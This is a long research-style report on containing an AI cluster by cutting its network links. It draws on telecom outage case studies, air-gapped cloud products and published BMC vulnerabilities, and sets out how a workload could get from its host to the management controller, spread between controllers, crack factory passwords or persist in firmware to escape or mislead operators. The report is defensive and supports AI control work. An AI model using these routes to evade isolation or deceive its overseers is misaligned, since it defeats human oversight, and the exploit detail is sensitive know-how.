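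Cisco, which made the routers, stated that they had performed as configured when they isolated themselves. Optus's chief executive told the committee that the company's team had not known about this safety feature. The team also had no plan for all of the routers isolating themselves at once.

The Optus outage made it hard for engineers to get into the network and make changes, so they had to visit sites in person, according to EFTM's *Optus CEO before Senate* (2023). Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage* describes physical and remote work that started at around 10:30 a.m., almost six and a half hours after the failure. Staff manually rebooted around 100 devices at 14 locations. More than half of the network's sites were working by noon, and Optus declared the outage over at 4:00 p.m., about 12 hours after it began.

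Optus engineers restored service by rebooting and looked for the root cause only afterward. Rebooting was enough, which is probably why Optus recovered in less than half the time Rogers took. Operators of an isolated AI cluster should be wary of rebooting before they find the cause, because a reboot can destroy the evidence they need.

Optus had invested heavily in spare equipment and routes. Parliament of Australia's *Risk and resiliency* records at least three separate fiber routes between major cities, a program of 42 regular tests, and an earlier simulation of a statewide outage. But according to iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8*, the company's head of networks acknowledged that these protections all depended on the core being operational. The fiber routes therefore did not help when the routers at their ends disconnected.

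The public evidence does not describe Optus's management network in detail, so it is unclear which part failed. A later government decision suggests that the management network depended on the core. A review published in March 2024 recommended requiring carriers to establish a way to reach and activate their network management tools remotely during a core outage, and the Australian government accepted this the following month. Optus reconfigured its gateway routers so that large routing changes could not spread through its network again.

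### Links that look alive

Optus and Rogers both had a problem that could also affect a backup management link. Mobile phones can use a rival carrier's network for emergency calls, but some do this only when they lose their own carrier's signal. Rogers's radio towers kept transmitting after its core network failed, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not carry their calls. Optus's 4G and 5G towers shut down automatically, but parts of its 3G network stayed on, and the company believes this stopped some phones from looking for another carrier.

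A management router with a cellular backup could have the same flaw. If it switches to the backup only when its main cable loses signal, unplugging the cable will trigger the switch, but blocking traffic further along the route may not. Operators who isolate a site by blocking traffic may therefore be left without the backup they wanted. If they unplug the main cable to cut the site off fully, they may open a cellular connection they had forgotten about.

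### CenturyLink, December 2018

At Rogers, the management network failed because the production network beneath it had failed, whereas at CenturyLink a fault in a management channel brought down the production network. The CenturyLink outage began on December 27, 2018, and lasted almost 37 hours, according to the US communications regulator, the FCC, which investigated it. The FCC blamed an equipment failure that a configuration error had made catastrophically worse, according to its summary, which Donelan (2019) posted to a mailing list for network engineers in *FCC*.

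The affected network connected distant cities by optical fiber and used Infinera nodes to direct traffic. The nodes carried customers' data and could also exchange management packets over a separate channel. *Summary of CenturyLink's December 27, 2018 outage* (2019), a blog post that reproduces part of the FCC's report, explains how this channel spread the fault.

1. A switching module in a Denver node generated four malformed management packets. Neither CenturyLink nor Infinera could determine why.
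2. Nodes normally discard malformed packets. These four had valid headers and checksums, so they looked genuine, and they were larger than 64 bytes, which apparently allowed them past a filter based on size.
3. Each packet carried a broadcast address, meaning that it was for every connected device. A node that received one sent copies to all its neighbors, including the node it had come from.
4. The packets had no expiration time, so the copying never stopped. If every node had three neighbors, four packets would become 12 after one step and more than 236,000 after ten.
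5. The flood used up the nodes' processing power. The modules inside each node that handle customers' data then fell out of step with one another, and the node could no longer carry traffic.

The overloaded nodes also stopped responding to CenturyLink's engineers. CenturyLink explained in a letter to customers, *Final Transport IP and Local Ethernet Network Event Multiple Markets NTM000022104021* (2018), that it first suspected a device in San Antonio. Isolating that device only partly relieved the trouble. Engineers could not work remotely on many sites, so CenturyLink sent staff to Kansas City, New Orleans, Atlanta and Chicago. About 13 hours after the outage began, engineers could again see the equipment in Atlanta and Chicago and resumed remote work there.

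CenturyLink's administrators used packet recordings to trace the fault to a module in Denver, which they removed about 17 hours into the outage. The flood continued because the packets already in the network kept multiplying. The Register's *How four rotten packets broke CenturyLink's network for 37 hours* (2019) reported that administrators needed another three hours to begin reaching the other nodes and stopping the packets, and that they could not see the whole network again until 11:30 the next morning. To repair the network, they filtered the packets and removed the channels between nodes. Some nodes also needed a reset or a visit from a technician who could log in locally.

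### Whether that channel was out-of-band

Some engineers discussing the outage at the time called the channel out-of-band. Naslund (2018) replied that it obviously was not, since its failure had taken down the in-band network.

It is more accurate to say that CenturyLink's management channel ran inside the production equipment than to call it out-of-band. That label is defensible if it only means that management packets travelled separately from customers' data, and the NSA uses the term broadly enough to include tunnels over the operational network. But the channel shared the nodes' processors with the work of moving customers' traffic, and this shared dependency turned a management fault into a national outage. CenturyLink's operators could not have fallen back on the channel either. According to BTW Media, it was on by default, and CenturyLink knew that it existed but had never configured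 or used it.

AI servers are better protected against this failure because a baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor. A flood of packets on the management network could overwhelm the BMCs without slowing the GPUs. For containment, this might be worse than the CenturyLink outage, since the workload would keep running while the operators lost their controls. The risk is greatest where all the BMCs share one network segment, as in NVIDIA's example configuration for its smaller clusters, because a broadcast packet reaches everything on its segment.

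The channel's default setting also matters for isolation, because a team that cuts every link it uses could easily overlook one it has never used. After the outage, CenturyLink disabled these channels throughout its network and improved its monitoring of processor and memory use. The FCC recommended that carriers turn off unused features, set alarms for overloaded equipment and keep backup procedures for equipment they cannot reach. CenturyLink's removal of management paths and Rogers's addition of them were both sensible responses to their own outages, but only CenturyLink's change would make a site easier to isolate.

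### The four outages compared

| Outage | Trigger | Why remote access failed | How staff regained control | Length | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | A maintenance command took down the backbone | Backbone and DNS down; the out-of-band failure remains unexplained | Engineers entered the data centers | About 7 hours | More testing and drills promised |
| Rogers, 2022 | Staff deleted a route filter | The management network ran over the failed core | Staff traveled to the routers, with other carriers' SIM cards for contact | About 26 hours | Separate management network; links from other carriers |
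| Optus, 2023 | Routing changes exceeded safety limits on almost 90 routers | Access apparently depended on the core | Staff rebooted about 100 devices at 14 locations | About 12 hours | Gateway routers reconfigured |
| CenturyLink, 2018 | Four malformed packets multiplied | The flood overloaded the nodes | Site visits, then filters and removal of the channel | Almost 37 hours | Channel disabled; better monitoring |

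The outage lengths measure how long customers went without service. For an isolated site, how long operators went without control matters more, but the record of that is incomplete. Rogers needed two hours to staff its own operations center, Optus took more than six hours to begin rebooting, and CenturyLink could not resume remote work in Atlanta and Chicago for about 13 hours. An owner with no trained staff at an AI site would probably be without control of it for at least several hours, even if nothing else went wrong.

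In some ways the accidents were harder to deal with than a deliberate isolation would be. They came without warning, and the carriers had to repair equipment across a whole country, while an AI cluster may occupy a single building. A company that isolates one site can also still use its offices, telephones and other data centers, and can have people at the site before it cuts the links.

In another way, the four outages were easier than a deliberate isolation, because everyone involved wanted the connections back and welcomed any path that worked. Nobody had to consider whether software on the disconnected machines might use a surviving path to get out, and the investigators had no reason to examine this. The outages therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a management path can be kept safely, though they are good evidence about whether one survives.

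These outages are mostly evidence about telecom companies, whose staff rely on the same network the company sells. An AI company that rents circuits from two outside carriers does not automatically have this problem, but it could create it by running its management traffic over its own backbone, as Google apparently did with its controllers.

Much of the record comes from the companies themselves, and some of their early statements were wrong or incomplete. Optus first told the Senate that 229 emergency calls had failed, then raised the figure to at least 2,697. CenturyLink said in its letter that 911 calls had gone through wherever it was the provider, but the Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission's *State regulators fine CenturyLink more than $1.3 million for 911 outage* reports the commission's finding that the company failed to complete at least 13,000 such calls in that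 state alone. *CenturyLink Can't Duck $1.3M Wash. 911 Outage Fine* (Dreid, 2025) reports that a state appeals court let the penalty stand. These errors concern customers' calls, not management networks, but they are a reason for caution about Facebook's account, which no regulator's investigation has supplemented as Xona Partners' report did for Rogers.

The largest limitation is probably how the cases were selected. Regulators and parliaments investigate outages that last for many hours, and loss of remote access is one of the things that makes an outage last. An engineer who repairs a router over a spare line in ten minutes has little reason to publish an account, and no regulator will ask for one. The closest example here to such a success is in Atlanta and Chicago, where CenturyLink's engineers resumed remote troubleshooting as soon as they could see the equipment again. The four failures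 show some of the ways a management path can break, but they cannot be used to estimate how often one works.

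## Planned disconnections, air-gapped clouds and drills

Those four disconnections were unplanned, but some cloud companies sell systems that can run without an outside link, mainly to governments and regulated businesses that want to keep control of their data. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has also deliberately cut one of its clouds off from its global network. In these cases, operators keep control mostly because their tools, and often the operators themselves, are already inside the isolated environment.

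### AWS disconnects its European cloud

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with data centers in the German state of Brandenburg. AWS's other regions, each a group of data centers in one part of the world, are largely independent but share a few functions, such as billing and account management. AWS's *Design approach* describes separate billing, account and identity systems for the European cloud. Operators there should therefore be able to log in without relying on a server in the United States, which would avoid one kind of shared dependency that may have locked out Facebook's engineers in 2021.

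According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only EU residents located in the EU control day-to-day operations, including access to the data centers. The rule doesn't require operators to be on site, so an operator in Dublin would satisfy it but would still need a network to reach the data centers in Brandenburg.

At the launch of Amazon's EU cloud, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, pointed out that nobody had yet tested whether it would work with all its connections to the United States cut. heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud* reports that the first customers had by then been using it for about six weeks.

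AWS ran its test on Saturday, October 24, 2026. The day before, Becker (2026) wrote in *AWS* that the plan was to operate the cloud for several hours without the company's global backbone.

| Outside connection | AWS's plan for the exercise |
|---|---|
| AWS's global backbone | Disconnected |
| Transfer interface for source code and software updates | Switched off |
| Internet links through European providers | In use, carrying the backbone's traffic as well |
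| Customers' private lines to the cloud | Unaffected |

A team made up entirely of EU residents was to run the exercise using only the European cloud's own hardware and software. AWS later called the exercise successful and described it as the first public technical demonstration that a sovereign cloud region could operate independently.

This assessment comes from AWS, which sells the product mainly on its independence. But AWS had announced the date in advance, and a serious hidden dependency on the backbone would probably have caused problems that customers could see. The exercise is therefore reasonable evidence that staff can run a large cloud for a few hours without the parent company's network, if the cloud has its own login system and operators.

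It is much weaker evidence about deliberate isolation, because the site stayed on the internet. Backbone traffic took a different route, and some of it could presumably still reach the United States. An operator in another city would have had a path to the servers the whole time. The equivalent for an AI cluster would be to unplug one of several uplinks and confirm that the others could carry the load. Isolating the Brandenburg site would also require cutting the European providers' links and every customer's private line.

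The AWS user guide describes a cloud that can keep operating indefinitely if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. The exercise lasted only a few hours, which is too short to test that claim. Certificates expire and clocks drift over weeks or months, and a site can run on old software for a long time before it needs an update it can't get.

Even so, the European cloud is the closest case here to an AI site that its owner might have to isolate. It normally runs connected because, Becker reports, the backbone gives it better performance, capacity and resilience. To isolate it, its staff had to cut a connection they use every day.

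The transfer interface would be worth copying at an AI site. In normal operation, reviewed copies of source code and software updates enter the EU through it, and a small amount of approved routine information leaves. Staff could stop that exchange by turning off one system. If the makers of a site's servers, switches, storage and cooling equipment each delivered updates over their own connections, staff would have to find and close every connection. AWS also keeps a copy of the cloud's source code in the EU, which could let engineers there repair the software during a long disconnection.

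AWS warned customers to expect brief interruptions at the start and end of the exercise, while other networks updated their routes. A management path that relies on switching to another route could have a similar interruption. Operators would then be unable to monitor the machines just after the disconnection, when they would most want to know how the AI system was reacting, and they might mistake a short delay for a failure of the backup route.

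### Clouds that need no outside link

Google and Microsoft sell cloud systems that customers can install in their own buildings. Both offer versions that, unlike an ordinary cloud, run the control plane on site. The control plane is the software that receives administrators' commands, checks their permissions and carries the commands out. If it runs in a distant data center, administrators lose their usual means of control when the site's links are cut.

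Google says the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud never needs a connection to Google's public cloud to manage its infrastructure, services or tools, and its datasheet describes the system as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". The customer can run the system or have a trusted partner host it, so the people with access are the customer's or the partner's staff. In the datasheet, Google also advertises GPUs and its own AI models, so at least some AI work can run under purely local control. However, Google promotes building applications with these models, which is a much smaller job than training a model on tens of thousands of GPUs.

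According to *Google Distributed Cloud*, an overview on a personal website, Google's system receives updates on physical media, costs considerably more than a connected system and is harder to operate.

Microsoft's counterpart, Azure Local, has a dependency that can stay hidden for weeks. An ordinary installation must connect to Azure, Microsoft's public cloud, at least once every 30 days, according to the independent analysts Directions on Microsoft (2025). A week-long test would not reveal this requirement. An AI cluster that relied on software with a similar one might run normally at first, then have problems a month into an isolation, when investigators could still be examining the machines.

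Microsoft's disconnected operations feature removes the need to connect to Microsoft's data centers. The control plane runs in a ready-made virtual machine on the customer's own servers, and administrators use a web portal and command line like Azure's. The customer needs extra hardware to host everything that Microsoft's data centers would otherwise provide. The owner of an AI site would similarly have to pay for servers in the building for login, monitoring and job control, and install them before an emergency.

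Microsoft lets customers choose between two ways of running the appliance:

- **Connected.** The appliance has a link to Azure, which makes support and updates easier. Traffic from the other servers stays on the customer's network.
- **Air-gapped.** The appliance has no link. The customer's staff carry updates in and take out the logs that support engineers need.

The connected option resembles an AI cluster that keeps its management uplink after cutting its main one. Only the appliance needs the outside link, so staff can easily find the link and unplug it. But the appliance also controls all the other machines, so a program that took it over would gain both the link and the controls. Leaving a leased circuit attached to the head nodes of a SuperPOD creates the same problem.

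With the air-gapped option, specialists outside the building can still help, but slowly. They see only the logs people bring them, and each further question requires another trip. Missing logs delayed Rogers' engineers for hours, and relying on couriers could slow an investigation in the same way. The advantage of the air gap is that software inside the site has no live connection to use. The software could still hide something in the files that people carry out, so someone would have to check them.

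Moving the control plane on site doesn't guarantee that every tool will work there. An opinion article in Computer Weekly, citing Microsoft's list of known issues, reports that Azure Kubernetes Service fails completely in fully air-gapped installations. Kubernetes starts, stops and moves packaged programs across many servers, so it does some of the same work as an AI cluster's job scheduler. Without it, operators might be unable to stop one program while leaving the others running. The article also reports that the control plane becomes less stable above 20 workload clusters. Microsoft may have fixed these problems since then, but they are a reason to test each tool separately instead of relying on a product's "disconnected" label.

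A local control plane also does not replace out-of-band management. Microsoft's appliance is software running on the customer's servers, so if it crashed or an intruder took it over, staff would need the BMCs.

A more basic difference between these clouds and an isolated AI cluster is the threats they were designed for. The clouds' designers wanted to keep outsiders out and keep the service running if a provider or a government withdrew its support. They had no particular reason to expect the customer's own workload to attack the control plane, and none of these companies reports testing its system against a workload that was trying to get out. Putting every tool inside the building solves the problem of remote access, but it also puts those tools within reach of whatever is running there. If the AI system is the reason for the isolation, the owner would have to protect the local control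 plane from the servers it controls, and an air gap around the whole site doesn't help with that.

Google designed its air-gapped system to run disconnected from the first day, so its customers never have to discover during an emergency which services they had been getting from elsewhere. The owner of a connected AI cluster would have to find those services and bring them on site, and could check the result only by disconnecting the cluster.

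### Drills that stop at the edge of the site

For years before its 2021 outage, Facebook ran "storm" drills in which it took a service, a data center or an entire region offline to stress the equipment and software involved. None of these drills covered the whole backbone, and after the outage the company promised to look for ways to simulate an outage on that scale. Optus's simulation had likewise covered only one state.

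Both companies practiced losing part of their infrastructure while the rest kept working. This left them unprepared for a failure of the whole network, but it is about the right scale for isolating one AI site. However, such a drill mainly tests the sites that are still connected. Facebook could learn whether its other regions would cope with the extra load, but not necessarily whether people inside the disconnected data center could run it by themselves.

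Facebook did not say whether the management connections stayed up when it took the data center "offline" for the drill. If it diverted users' traffic but left those connections up, its engineers could watch and control the data center throughout, and the drill could not have revealed that they would lose access in a real disconnection.

The AWS exercise came closer to testing the disconnected side, since the team could use only equipment and software that belonged to the European cloud. A drill for an AI site would have to go further and cut the internet links, the management uplink and any cellular modem. The people in the building would then try to log in, check the state of the machines, stop one job, turn off one server through its BMC and bring the site back, all without phoning anyone for a password. The owner could start with a few racks and a harmless workload, because the first attempt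 may well fail.

A drill of a few hours would expose a missing local account, a locked switch port or a dependence on a login server in another city. To find a 30-day check-in requirement, the owner would need a much longer drill, or a separate test system that engineers could leave disconnected for a couple of months while the main cluster kept running.

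## Weaknesses of management controllers in laboratory studies, internet scans and attacks

A drill can show whether staff in an isolated building can turn off a server through its baseboard management controller (BMC), but not whether anyone else could. Whoever controls a BMC controls its server and has a foothold on the management network. Farmer explained in *IPMI* (2013), an early study of these controllers, that the BMC can take over the host's memory and its input and output, while the host has almost no way to find out what the BMC is doing.

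Attacks that involve a BMC can go in three directions:

- **From the network to a BMC.** An outsider, or someone already on the management network, gets past the BMC's login.
- **From a host to its own BMC.** Software on the server uses the connections inside the machine.
- **From one BMC to others.** A program running on one BMC attacks its neighbors over the management network.

Cutting a site's outside links stops outsiders from reaching the BMCs, but it doesn't stop attacks that start from a host or another BMC, because their traffic never leaves the building. A program that could get from its host to the BMC, and from there to other BMCs, could control servers it had no access to on the production network. If the operators had kept a management uplink, the program could also try to get out through it.

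### From the network to a BMC

Under IPMI, the older of the two management standards, the BMC sends back a code computed from the account's password before the person logging in has proved their identity. An attacker can test guesses against this code on other computers, so the BMC records no failed logins and doesn't lock the account. A manufacturer can't remove this weakness and still follow version 2.0 of the standard. The BMC also has to store the password in a recoverable form, because it needs the password to compute the code.

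In January 2013, Farmer described a wider problem in which administrators gave whole groups of servers the same BMC password and seldom changed it. Farmer had studied the subject in spare time with three servers, and called the paper a sketch that drew fairly broad conclusions from a little evidence. That August, Bonkoski, Bielawski and Halderman (2013) of the University of Michigan examined the same technology in *Illuminating the Security Issues Surrounding Lights-Out Server Management*. HD Moore (2026), in the conference slides *Lights Out*, credits them with counting 100,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, roughly 40% of them vulnerable.

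Some of the problems of 2013 had simple fixes. One IPMI option, which owners can turn off, allowed people to log in without a password, and CISA's *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)* warned that many devices had it on by default. Supermicro, a large server maker, released new firmware that appeared to fix many of the flaws in its BMCs, according to the security company Rapid7 (2013), which had found over 35,000 Supermicro BMCs exposed to the internet.

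Exposed controllers still send password hashes before login, and faster hardware has made this more dangerous. Supermicro now gives each server its own factory password of ten capital letters, which allows 26^10, or about 141 trillion, possibilities. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports an estimate by the security firm Lava that eight GPUs could try them all in about an hour. A program that controlled only a few of an AI cluster's thousands of GPUs could therefore recover such a password unless staff had replaced it with a stronger one. Supermicro accepted that the scenario was plausible, repeated its advice to change the factory password during setup, and said it would consider longer passwords for future hardware.

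Other flaws let an attacker in without a password. In 2026, researchers at runZero, a company headed by Moore that identifies devices on networks, examined 282 firmware versions from 40 makers. They confirmed 123 flaws, nine of them critical. Most require a valid login, but four chains of flaws, in three makers' firmware, give an attacker full administrator rights without one. The team ran its attacks on nine physical servers from two makers and did much of the remaining work on emulated equipment.

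runZero lists affected products from Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Fujitsu and others, and is withholding technical details while the makers prepare repairs. Moore's team used language models for much of the analysis, and they processed 38 billion tokens, or pieces of text, in a month. An AI system at an isolated site could conceivably do similar work, so it is only weak reassurance if nobody has published a flaw in the site's particular BMCs.

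### From a host to its own BMC

Software on a host often needs no password to control the BMC. Farmer reported that anyone with an administrator's account on a server could send its BMC any IPMI command, including those that add accounts, change passwords and turn on network services. Moore's slides from thirteen years later show much the same. OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, runs commands from the host with administrator rights even if the same commands would need a login over the network. HPE's iLO 4 controllers have a similar channel that logs host software in automatically.

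This is convenient for setting up a new server or replacing a forgotten password. It also relies on the host's administrator being entitled to control the BMC, which is no longer true if an AI system has taken over the host. The software still needs administrator rights (root) to use these channels. Operators can withhold root from ordinary jobs, so that a program would first have to break out of its restrictions.

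ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 BMC chips also had a hardware weakness. Their internal bridges let a host read and change all of the BMC's memory. Researchers disclosed this in January 2019 as CVE-2019-6260 (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws). Firmware can switch the bridges off, but according to Moore, affected equipment kept shipping for years.

An attacker who controls a host can also use its BMC to damage the server. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) tested a Supermicro X11SSL-CF board with an Intel Xeon processor. They assumed the attacker had root on the host but no BMC password and no physical access. On this board, the BMC can send commands to the regulator that sets the processor's voltage. They twice raised the voltage from its normal range, which has a maximum of 1.52 volts, to about 2.84 volts for roughly a millisecond, and destroyed the processor within seconds. They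 repeated the result on a second processor, then stopped for environmental and financial reasons.

Lowering the voltage caused errors in calculations. Chen and Oswald ran 253 tests over about nine hours, and in 66 of them the error let them work out a secret key. The key was inside SGX, a protected area that Intel designed to keep secrets even from the host's administrator.

Supermicro acknowledged the problem and was looking into fixes for that generation of boards. The company said the attack does not work on its next generation, which checks BMC firmware before installing it and filters commands to the voltage regulator. Intel examined its own server boards and did not find them vulnerable.

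A program that destroyed its own processor would not escape from an isolated site, and would presumably stop running on that server. But it could destroy evidence in the server's memory or threaten to damage expensive equipment. Chen and Oswald tested one model of processor and no GPUs, so their results don't show how much harm a program could do to an AI server.

A BMC may also connect to the production network. On some boards it has its own port and cable, while on others it shares the host's network card, so its traffic goes to the production switch under rules that staff wrote for the server. Moore's slides show that the same chip supports both arrangements and that a command to the BMC can change from one to the other. If the board has both connections, operators who unplug the management network might still be able to reach some BMCs over the production network. A program in control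 of a BMC might also be able to change its connection. Separate switches and cables are therefore not enough to keep the two networks apart if the BMC can join either one.

### From one BMC to others

A program on one BMC can send traffic to others unless the management switches block it. To take control of them, it needs their passwords or a flaw it can exploit without a password. AI clusters often contain thousands of identical servers, so an exploit that works on one BMC would probably work on others in the cluster.

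From each new BMC, the program could try to take over the host. NVIDIA's security researchers took over a host this way using flaws in BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. NVIDIA reports that the team found 18 flaws without the source code and built nine working attacks. One attack took over the BMC during login, before it checked a password, while others needed a valid account. The team then used the BMC's remote console to open a command line on the host without a host password.

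The host did not have Secure Boot turned on, which lets a computer start only approved software, but the team confirmed that it could turn Secure Boot off from the BMC. AMI fixed the flaws and coordinated the fixes with its customers. Moore's slides date this research to 2023. They also chart how far an attacker could get for seven products, including NVIDIA's BlueField-3. BlueField cards carry the host's outside traffic in some SuperPOD racks, so an attacker who controls one might also get onto the production network.

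Several researchers have warned that an attack could spread across a whole management network. *A Historic First*, by the firmware-security company Eclypsium, describes how an attacker could move from one BMC to thousands of others and make their servers restart continuously. Operators would have to visit the machines to stop it. *SD-WAN Threat Landscape* (Gordeychik and Kolegov, 2018) says that attackers can use malicious BMC software to move from the hosts' networks to management networks that are supposed to be isolated. Both works present this as a danger, not as an experimental result.

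The individual steps are better established. Chen and Oswald got from a host to its BMC, Moore's team got into BMCs over a network without a password, and NVIDIA's team got from a BMC to its host. But they used different equipment, and a program would need all three steps to work at the same site. The design of the management network also matters. The single segment in NVIDIA's BasePOD example would leave neighboring BMCs within reach. Cisco's port-by-port blocking would make the attack much harder, though a BMC could still try to attack the jump host or management server that contacts it.

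### What internet scans count

Most counts of exposed BMCs start with a service such as Shodan, which contacts addresses across the internet and records the responses. Researchers search those records for signs of a BMC, such as the title of its login page or the name on its security certificate. They may then contact each address themselves to see what it supports.

Recent BMC totals differ widely because researchers count different things. Lava found 36,872 BMCs that answered IPMI, Help Net Security reported in July 2026. A month later, Moore reported 83,659 BMCs, but that total also includes those using Redfish or a web page. Moore found 40,634 that answered IPMI, which is much closer to Lava's figure. Their counts of BMCs that send out a password hash before login are also close, at 24,650 for Lava and 24,129 for Moore.

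Scanners can also mistake decoys for real equipment. The team classified 22% of the 126,151 addresses that responded to Moore's scan as honeypots, which are systems that security researchers set up to attract attackers. The scan also found 6,345 console servers and 875 power distribution units. An attacker who got into one of these devices could affect many machines at once.

An internet scan can't reach a management network that has no connection to the internet, so its results provide little evidence about the BMCs in a well-designed AI cluster. Those BMCs might be better protected because their owner took more care, or worse protected because the owner relied on the network's isolation and neglected passwords and updates. Moore's team ran the same tests on equipment inside corporate networks and found some support for the second possibility.

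| Share of devices | Public internet (125,430 devices) | Inside corporate networks (130,448 devices) |
|---|---|---|
| Send out the password code before login | 18.6% | 47.4% |
| Give access without a password through flaws known before the 2026 research | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Give access without a password, with the new flaws included | 22.9% | 29.2% |

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the internet total includes the decoys and the corporate sample has none. Without the decoys, the internet figure in the last row would be about 29%, the same as inside corporate networks. The other two rows would still differ, with roughly 24% on the internet against 47% inside corporate networks for the password code, and 2.5% against 8.3% for older flaws. Moore suggests that the internet sample has a strong survivor bias, presumably because attackers or owners have already dealt with many of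 the easiest targets.

Moore's team identified 694 working HPE servers, at 84 organizations, that still used their factory passwords. Only six were on the public internet, so an internet scan would have missed the rest. Nearly all 694 were from the iLO 4 generation. The team found almost none in newer generations, but it had not searched all the possible passwords for those. Firmware updates did not solve the problem, since 269 of the servers ran the last version HPE released for iLO 4.

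Neither sample separates AI clusters from other equipment. The closest evidence comes from a US company that rents out GPU servers and permits outside testing. Lava tested two neighboring addresses there and recovered passwords matching Supermicro's factory format from both. It reported this to the company, which closed the exposure. Two servers at one company are too few to estimate how common the mistake is, but they show that expensive AI hardware isn't always carefully managed.

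### Attacks outside the laboratory

On June 25, 2025, CISA added CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware, to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. AMI gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. Eclypsium, which discovered it, says it was the first BMC flaw in the catalog.

The flaw concerned the optional Redfish connection between a host and its management service. An attacker could make a request appear to come from the server's own host, and the BMC would accept it without a password, giving the attacker full administrative access. According to Eclypsium, an attacker could use this access to install malicious firmware, permanently damage hardware with excessive voltage or make the server restart endlessly. The UAE Cyber Security Council warned that both local and remote attackers could use the flaw, so it would remain a danger at an isolated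 site.

Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports that the flaw appeared after AMI had fixed a similar one from 2023. It affected equipment from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack (The Hacker News, 2025). The US National Vulnerability Database also lists several NetApp products, so replacing or updating only the servers might not remove the flaw from a management network.

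AMI released its patch on March 11, 2025, but server makers had to build it into their own updates. HPE published a security bulletin on March 20, while Asus took longer to patch four of its motherboards, according to TechRadar's *Asus patches security flaw which could have bricked servers*. SecurityWeek reports that AMI's BMCs are in millions of devices. Installing the update requires taking each device out of service for a time, so the owner of a busy AI cluster would have a reason to postpone it.

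CISA's notice reports evidence of active exploitation but does not identify the attackers, victims or damage. NVD lists a July 16 deadline for US federal agencies to act. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* counted 4,110 exposed devices that probably ran AMI's firmware, judging by their security certificates. Censys could not see the firmware versions, so some may already have been patched.

Attackers had used BMC flaws before CISA listed one. According to Moore's slides, attackers exploited an HPE flaw and ran a ransomware campaign that got in through BMCs in 2017 and 2018. More recently, Lava found a ransom note on the login page of an exposed HPE controller. Help Net Security says it is unconfirmed whether anyone encrypted the server's data, but someone evidently had enough access to change the page.

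Moore also describes iLOBleed, malware that the security firm Amnpardaz reported in 2021. By this account, it stayed in the firmware of HPE iLO 4 controllers and could erase the host's disks on command. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, the malware simulated the update and remained in place.

A program like this could mislead operators at an isolated site, who rely on BMCs to report whether a server is on. Farmer had warned that a compromised BMC could return false responses to even basic queries. Staff could check its reports against electricity readings from the rack's power equipment. A malicious program on the BMC would keep running after the host was turned off, until someone cut power to the whole server. It could start again when power was restored, even if staff had reinstalled the host's operating system and replaced its disks, because the BMC stores its firmware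 separately. Staff would need to check that firmware independently before reconnecting the site.

These accounts are good evidence that attackers value BMCs, but they describe people who broke in from outside. None describes a workload that escaped through a management network it had reached from its own host.

### Defenses and how far they have spread

Makers try to keep malicious programs out of BMCs by signing their firmware. The maker adds a digital signature to each version, and the BMC checks the signature before it installs an update. This protection is only as good as the check, and Supermicro needed three rounds of repairs to fix the one on some of its boards. Matrosov and Pagani (2026), in *Broken Trust*, slides by two researchers at the firmware-security company Binarly, give the sequence:

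1. In January 2025, Supermicro repaired a flaw that let a BMC accept altered firmware.
2. Binarly found a way around the repair and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro released repairs for both in September.
3. In October, Binarly bypassed both of those repairs.
4. In January 2026, Supermicro released a further set.

Binarly studied Supermicro's X12STW-F and X13SEM-F boards. According to its report, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, an attacker who wanted to install altered firmware would already need administrator access to the BMC or would have to trick an administrator into installing it. Matrosov and Pagani consider the latest fixes effective but note two remaining weaknesses. Supermicro did not replace the keys it uses to sign firmware, so old, flawed versions still have valid signatures. Other changes currently prevent anyone from reinstalling those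 versions, but a way to do so may emerge later. On the X13SEM-F, part of the firmware check moved from a protected area into ordinary BMC software, where an attacker with full control of the BMC could bypass it.

Supermicro had described the X12STW-F's generation as safe from Chen and Oswald's voltage attack, partly because of its secure firmware updates. That generation also filters commands to the voltage regulator, so it is unclear whether Binarly's findings would have made the attack possible again.

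A hardware root of trust is a component that verifies the firmware when the BMC starts, and it should be very hard for software to change. It is meant to catch altered firmware that gets past the first check. One of the 2025 flaws in Supermicro's products also let an attacker bypass it, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware*.

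Malicious programs can also persist outside the firmware. Moore's team found that some BMCs accept unsigned backup files of their settings. An attacker with administrator access could use such a file to plant a program that survives a BMC reset. The team confirmed this on about four generations of equipment.

OpenBMC is open source, so outsiders can inspect its code and the owner of a large cluster can fix it without waiting for a server maker. Moore expects it to become the usual choice and names Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies among its users, but does not say how many servers run it. OpenBMC has had serious flaws despite its open code. Google's researchers found one in 2021 that received the maximum severity score, and runZero lists OpenBMC among the products affected by its 2026 findings.

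For an isolated AI site, the most relevant defense is to block the host's path to its own BMC. OpenBMC has an optional filter that limits which commands a host can send, and Lenovo lets owners reduce the host's rights. Some companies that rent out whole servers disable the main channel, according to Moore. A customer with root could otherwise tamper with the BMC before the next customer arrives, and Eclypsium demonstrated in 2019 that malicious BMC firmware could survive such a change. An AI cluster owner who doesn't trust the workload faces much the same risk, though it is unclear how many such owners block the channel.

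Blocking the IPMI channel between a server and its management hardware can disrupt legitimate software. *Securing Network-Booting Linux Systems at the Example of bwLehrpool and bwForCluster NEMO* (Moser, 2023) describes a university computing cluster in Freiburg, Germany, that starts its servers over the network. Each server receives its settings in an encrypted file and reads the key to that file through the IPMI channel. If the staff closed the channel completely, the servers could no longer decrypt their settings. The staff would have to allow that one request or store the key elsewhere, and many data center servers lack the security chip that would normally hold it.

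## What tests with AI agents show about separated networks

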